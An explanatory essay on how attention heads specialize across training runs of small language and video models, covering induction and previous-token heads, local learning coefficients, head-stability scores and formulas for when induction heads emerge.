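In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a small attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads, then retrained it with three more seeds. They classified heads as previous-token heads, current-token heads (which attend to the token at their own position) or induction heads. They called the rest *multigram heads*, because these mostly help predict common sequences of a few tokens, sometimes with gaps.

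Counting layers and heads from zero, the heads outside the multigram group were:

| Run | Current-token | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 1.3 |

Every run had all the roles, and each of the three roles in the table always appeared in the same layer. For induction heads, this follows from the architecture, since they need the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The number of heads per role varied between one and two. The current-token head was head 6 in two of the four runs, but if each run placed it at random among the eight positions, at least two runs would match 59% of the time.

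The two runs with two induction heads were also the only ones with two previous-token heads. This is weak evidence that each induction head needs its own previous-token head, because if two runs were picked at random for each role independently, the same two would be picked one time in six.

### How complex a head is

Wang and colleagues also wanted to follow how the heads came to differ during training. They used the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Consider all the weights near the trained ones whose loss is within t of the trained loss, and let V(t) be the volume they fill. The coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as t approaches zero:

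V(t/2) / V(t) ≈ 2^(−λ)

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the allowed values run from −√t to √t. Halving t divides this range by √2, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

The *refined* coefficient varies the weights of only one head, and it can measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. A head has a high value if many of its weights have to be right for that text. Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a language model, so Wang and colleagues moved the head's weights randomly around their trained values and estimated λ from the average rise in loss. The estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so the researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

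The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated by type. The model learned which tokens follow each other before learning longer sequences. Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads. Automatic grouping of the curves recovered the types researchers had assigned from the heads' behavior. In the second layer, values were higher for heads that had memorized more sequences and low for induction heads, which makes sense because a rule for matching and copying takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences.

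The groups from the first run also sorted most heads correctly in the other three, so heads of the same type tend to have similar histories in different runs. There were exceptions, such as in run 3, where the method failed to separate the current-token head from the others.

The two induction heads in run 1 ended with nearly identical values on general text, but head 1.6 had a clearly higher value on code. The predictions that suffered most when researchers removed head 1.6 also involved more punctuation and special characters than those for the other head. The second induction head is therefore not just a copy of the first, much like the pair in GPT-2 small that respond to matches of different lengths. In runs 2 and 3, a single head presumably covers both kinds of text. Whether the same roles recur depends on how narrowly one defines them, since all four runs have induction heads but only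 two could have a separate one for code.

Some narrow roles may appear in one training run but not another. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that differed only in their starting weights. The models had similar numbers of heads that attend to neighboring positions, but only one had a head that focused on place names. Their average summarization scores were almost the same, so a model apparently doesn't need a dedicated head for places.

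### Why several induction heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied duplicate induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The task resembled the handwritten-character task in *Strategy Coopetition*, but the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

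All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and head 3 was the first and the strongest. The full model was 99.99% accurate. Accuracy was about 98% both when head 3 was the only active head in its layer and when it was removed and the other seven were active. Removing any other single head made almost no difference.

The extra second-layer heads helped the model learn sooner. Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different one of the layer's eight heads as the only one switched on throughout training. Every head learned the task nearly perfectly on its own, but later than the full layer did.

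Head 3 was also the fastest to learn alone, which led the researchers to suggest that heads race to reduce the loss. The evidence for a race is limited, since the fastest of eight heads would also be the strongest by chance one time in eight. The other heads did not emerge in the order of how fast they learned alone. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest on its own, perhaps because it benefits from head 3.

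In regression with linear attention, the other heads stopped learning a direction once one head had learned it. Classifiers probably behave differently because of their loss. A regression model gets worse if it overshoots its target, but a classifier's loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct answer grows, so a second head that copies the same label still helps a little. The number of strong induction heads would then depend on how much the other heads had learned by the time little error remained. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found one strong induction head in some runs and two in others, but nobody has tested it.

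Singh and colleagues also found three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each could, on its own, give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy, and the connections between the two kinds of head were many-to-many. This is another reason to doubt that every induction head needs its own previous-token head.

Duplicate heads may also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for training examples that promote induction heads, compared how induction scores changed across heads. In Pythia-14M, most heads changed in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the larger Pythia-160M, some heads weakened considerably while others strengthened.

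### Matching heads between runs

With more layers and more seeds, researchers can't classify every head by hand. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead compared attention patterns, which have the same meaning in every run because each entry is the attention from one token to another. They trained 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They trained each design 50 times, except those the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times.

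For two heads in different runs, they flattened the attention patterns into vectors, took the cosine similarity on each prompt and averaged it over 100 prompts. The stability of a head h is then

S_h = average over the other runs of (highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer)

Taking the highest similarity makes the order of the heads irrelevant. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. In designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. When heads could match heads in any layer, most of the best matches still came from the same layer, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across layers.

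The score shows whether a similar head exists, but not how many there are. If one run has two induction heads and another has one, both heads in the first run can match the same head in the second and get high scores.

A score of 0.70 is also hard to interpret. Suppose two heads give 80% of their attention to the first token of a text and the other 20% to different tokens. The cosine similarity of their attention is 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94, although they may do unrelated work with the remaining 20%. If all the heads in a layer have similar attention patterns, any of them will be a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer differed most from one another in the middle of the model, so part of the dip in stability there could come from their greater variety. Comparing each best match with the average match in the same layer would help separate the effect of variety from a real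 drop in stability.

Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply. Part of the drop may be mechanical, because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern there. That token makes up a larger share of a short prompt.

Bali and colleagues found that training with AdamW, a version of Adam that adds weight decay, made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in all attention-only designs, with almost no change in perplexity. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, which fits an effect of weight decay. But weight decay could raise the stability score either by leading different runs to the same roles or by making the heads within each layer more alike, which Xiao and colleagues' toy model would predict.

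In later layers, removing one of the less stable heads tended to affect perplexity more than removing a stable one from the same layer, although the correlations were small and noisy. Unstable heads therefore aren't simply idle heads that drift at random.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads. This would make sense if different sets of heads can add up to nearly the same result, just as circuits with different connections worked equally well for rare and common words. However, Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a method that ignores rotations and the heads with one that doesn't, so the scores aren't on the same scale.

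### The same time but a different layer

The Pythia language models come with versions saved throughout training and, for several sizes, nine additional seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used them to study ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the preceding word, which settles its meaning.

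In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads, attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Permutation symmetry can't explain this difference, since it covers only swaps within a layer. The head seems able to form in either layer, and the seed apparently determines which.

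The heads in the two layers might not have quite the same function. In the main Pythia-14M model, the head with the strongest attention to the deciding word mostly attended to the previous token. When the text read "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Rivière and Trott ran this check on the main model but not on the nine seeds.

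Roles can also move during a single run. Removing the head that found "friendly" did more damage earlier in training, while removing the previous-token head did more damage later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this "passing the baton". So even within one model, a head's index may not identify its role without the training step.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention to the previous token in nine seeds each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each model, Trott used the head that attended most to the previous token. This attention usually emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. The heads' locations varied much more. In larger models, this attention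 emerged somewhat earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak.

### Agreement in the first block of video models

Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, looked for recurring heads in models that generate video. These models are made of blocks, and in each block one set of heads moves information between the 16 frames of a clip. The researchers trained models of three sizes with three seeds each and measured how concentrated each head's attention was:

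concentration = 1 − (entropy of the attention weights) / log 16

The result is 0 if a head attends equally to all frames, 0.75 if it attends equally to only two, and 1 if it attends to only one. Heads were selected if their concentration rose by more than 0.1 during training and its curve had a statistically detectable bend.

Only a small minority of heads qualified, and the number varied widely between runs. In the largest model, which has 588 such heads, 75 qualified in one run, 26 in another and 23 in the third. Many heads were close to the cutoff of 0.1, so small differences between runs could change the count considerably.

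Two runs of the 760-million-parameter model selected 16 and 23 of 448 heads, and five heads had the same block and index in both. This overlap is consistent with chance, because all five were in the first block, where each run had selected 8 of the 16 heads. Random selection within that block would give 8 × 8/16 = 4 matches on average, and five or more 31% of the time. Scattering the selected heads at random across the whole model would give only 0.8 matches on average, but that baseline ignores their concentration in the first block. In the largest model, the first block had six matches, compared with 5.7 expected by chance. Outside the first block, none of the nine comparisons between runs of the same size met the researchers' threshold for agreement.

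The runs also developed similar attention patterns. In the 760-million-parameter model, nearly all the selected heads Ha and colleagues examined attended either to the current frame or to neighboring frames. In one run, six heads attended to the current frame and seven to neighboring frames. In the other, 14 attended to the current frame and six to neighboring frames. Head 15 of the first block attended mostly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in the other.

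These heads clearly differ from one another, but it is less certain that they serve distinct functions. Removing ten selected heads had no detectable effect on the study's main measure of video quality. But that measure depends mostly on how much motion a clip contains, so the result doesn't rule out that the heads have a function.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

The timing of a role is easier to predict than its location. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much the best induction head in a model attends to the right token in repeated random text. They took the start of the rise in this score as the time of emergence. For a model that processes B sequences of C tokens in each update, the number of updates until then is

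U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the wait works out to about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of sequences shortens the wait to about 2,200 updates but raises the token count to 71 million. Larger updates are more informative, but not in proportion to their size.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size as a predictor did not significantly improve the formula. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more seeds, the emergence times varied little.

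This correlation is limited evidence that the formula can forecast, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same models. The number of tokens also equals U × B × C, so B and C appear in both the predicted and the observed values, which alone produces some correlation. The model of Wang and colleagues, which was not part of the fit, provides an informal test. It processed 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, for which the formula predicts induction heads after about 1,400 updates. But after 8,500 updates, the heads that later became induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. With 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the model is well outside the range of the fit. The constant of 574,000 therefore probably depends on details of training that the formula omits.

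The data also affect when induction heads appear. Singh and colleagues traced their sudden appearance to three parts that have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. When they supplied two from the start, the third developed smoothly. More classes of characters slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. They suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

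Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with controlled repetition. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that complete a pattern A B … A, and *reliability* is how often B then follows. The boundary they fitted between models with and without strong induction heads is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens complete the pattern, B has to follow about 37% of the time; if only 1% do, it has to follow about 89% of the time. In natural text, sequence length also matters, because short sequences contain few repetitions. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads.

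### What one could forecast before training

If Wang and colleagues trained their two-layer model a fifth time, it would probably develop a current-token head and at least one previous-token head in the first layer, and at least one induction head in the second. The timing in the earlier runs is probably the best guide to when these heads would appear, since timing varies much less between seeds than between training setups.

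Based on four runs, another run is about equally likely to produce one induction head or two. In a deeper model, a head's layer would also be uncertain, especially near the middle, and we could predict only a range of layers or a probability for each one.

Before the starting weights are drawn, no theory can predict which of eight heads will fill a single-head role with better than one-in-eight accuracy. Once the weights are drawn, a better forecast is possible in principle, and the starting overlaps allowed one in the model of Sagitova and colleagues. In a language model, nobody knows which properties of the starting weights to measure. The race between heads that Singh and colleagues describe suggests a practical substitute, which is to train each head alone for a while and predict that the fastest learner will fill the role. This would have correctly picked the strongest head in their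 experiment, but they tried only one set of starting weights, and each head needed its own training run.
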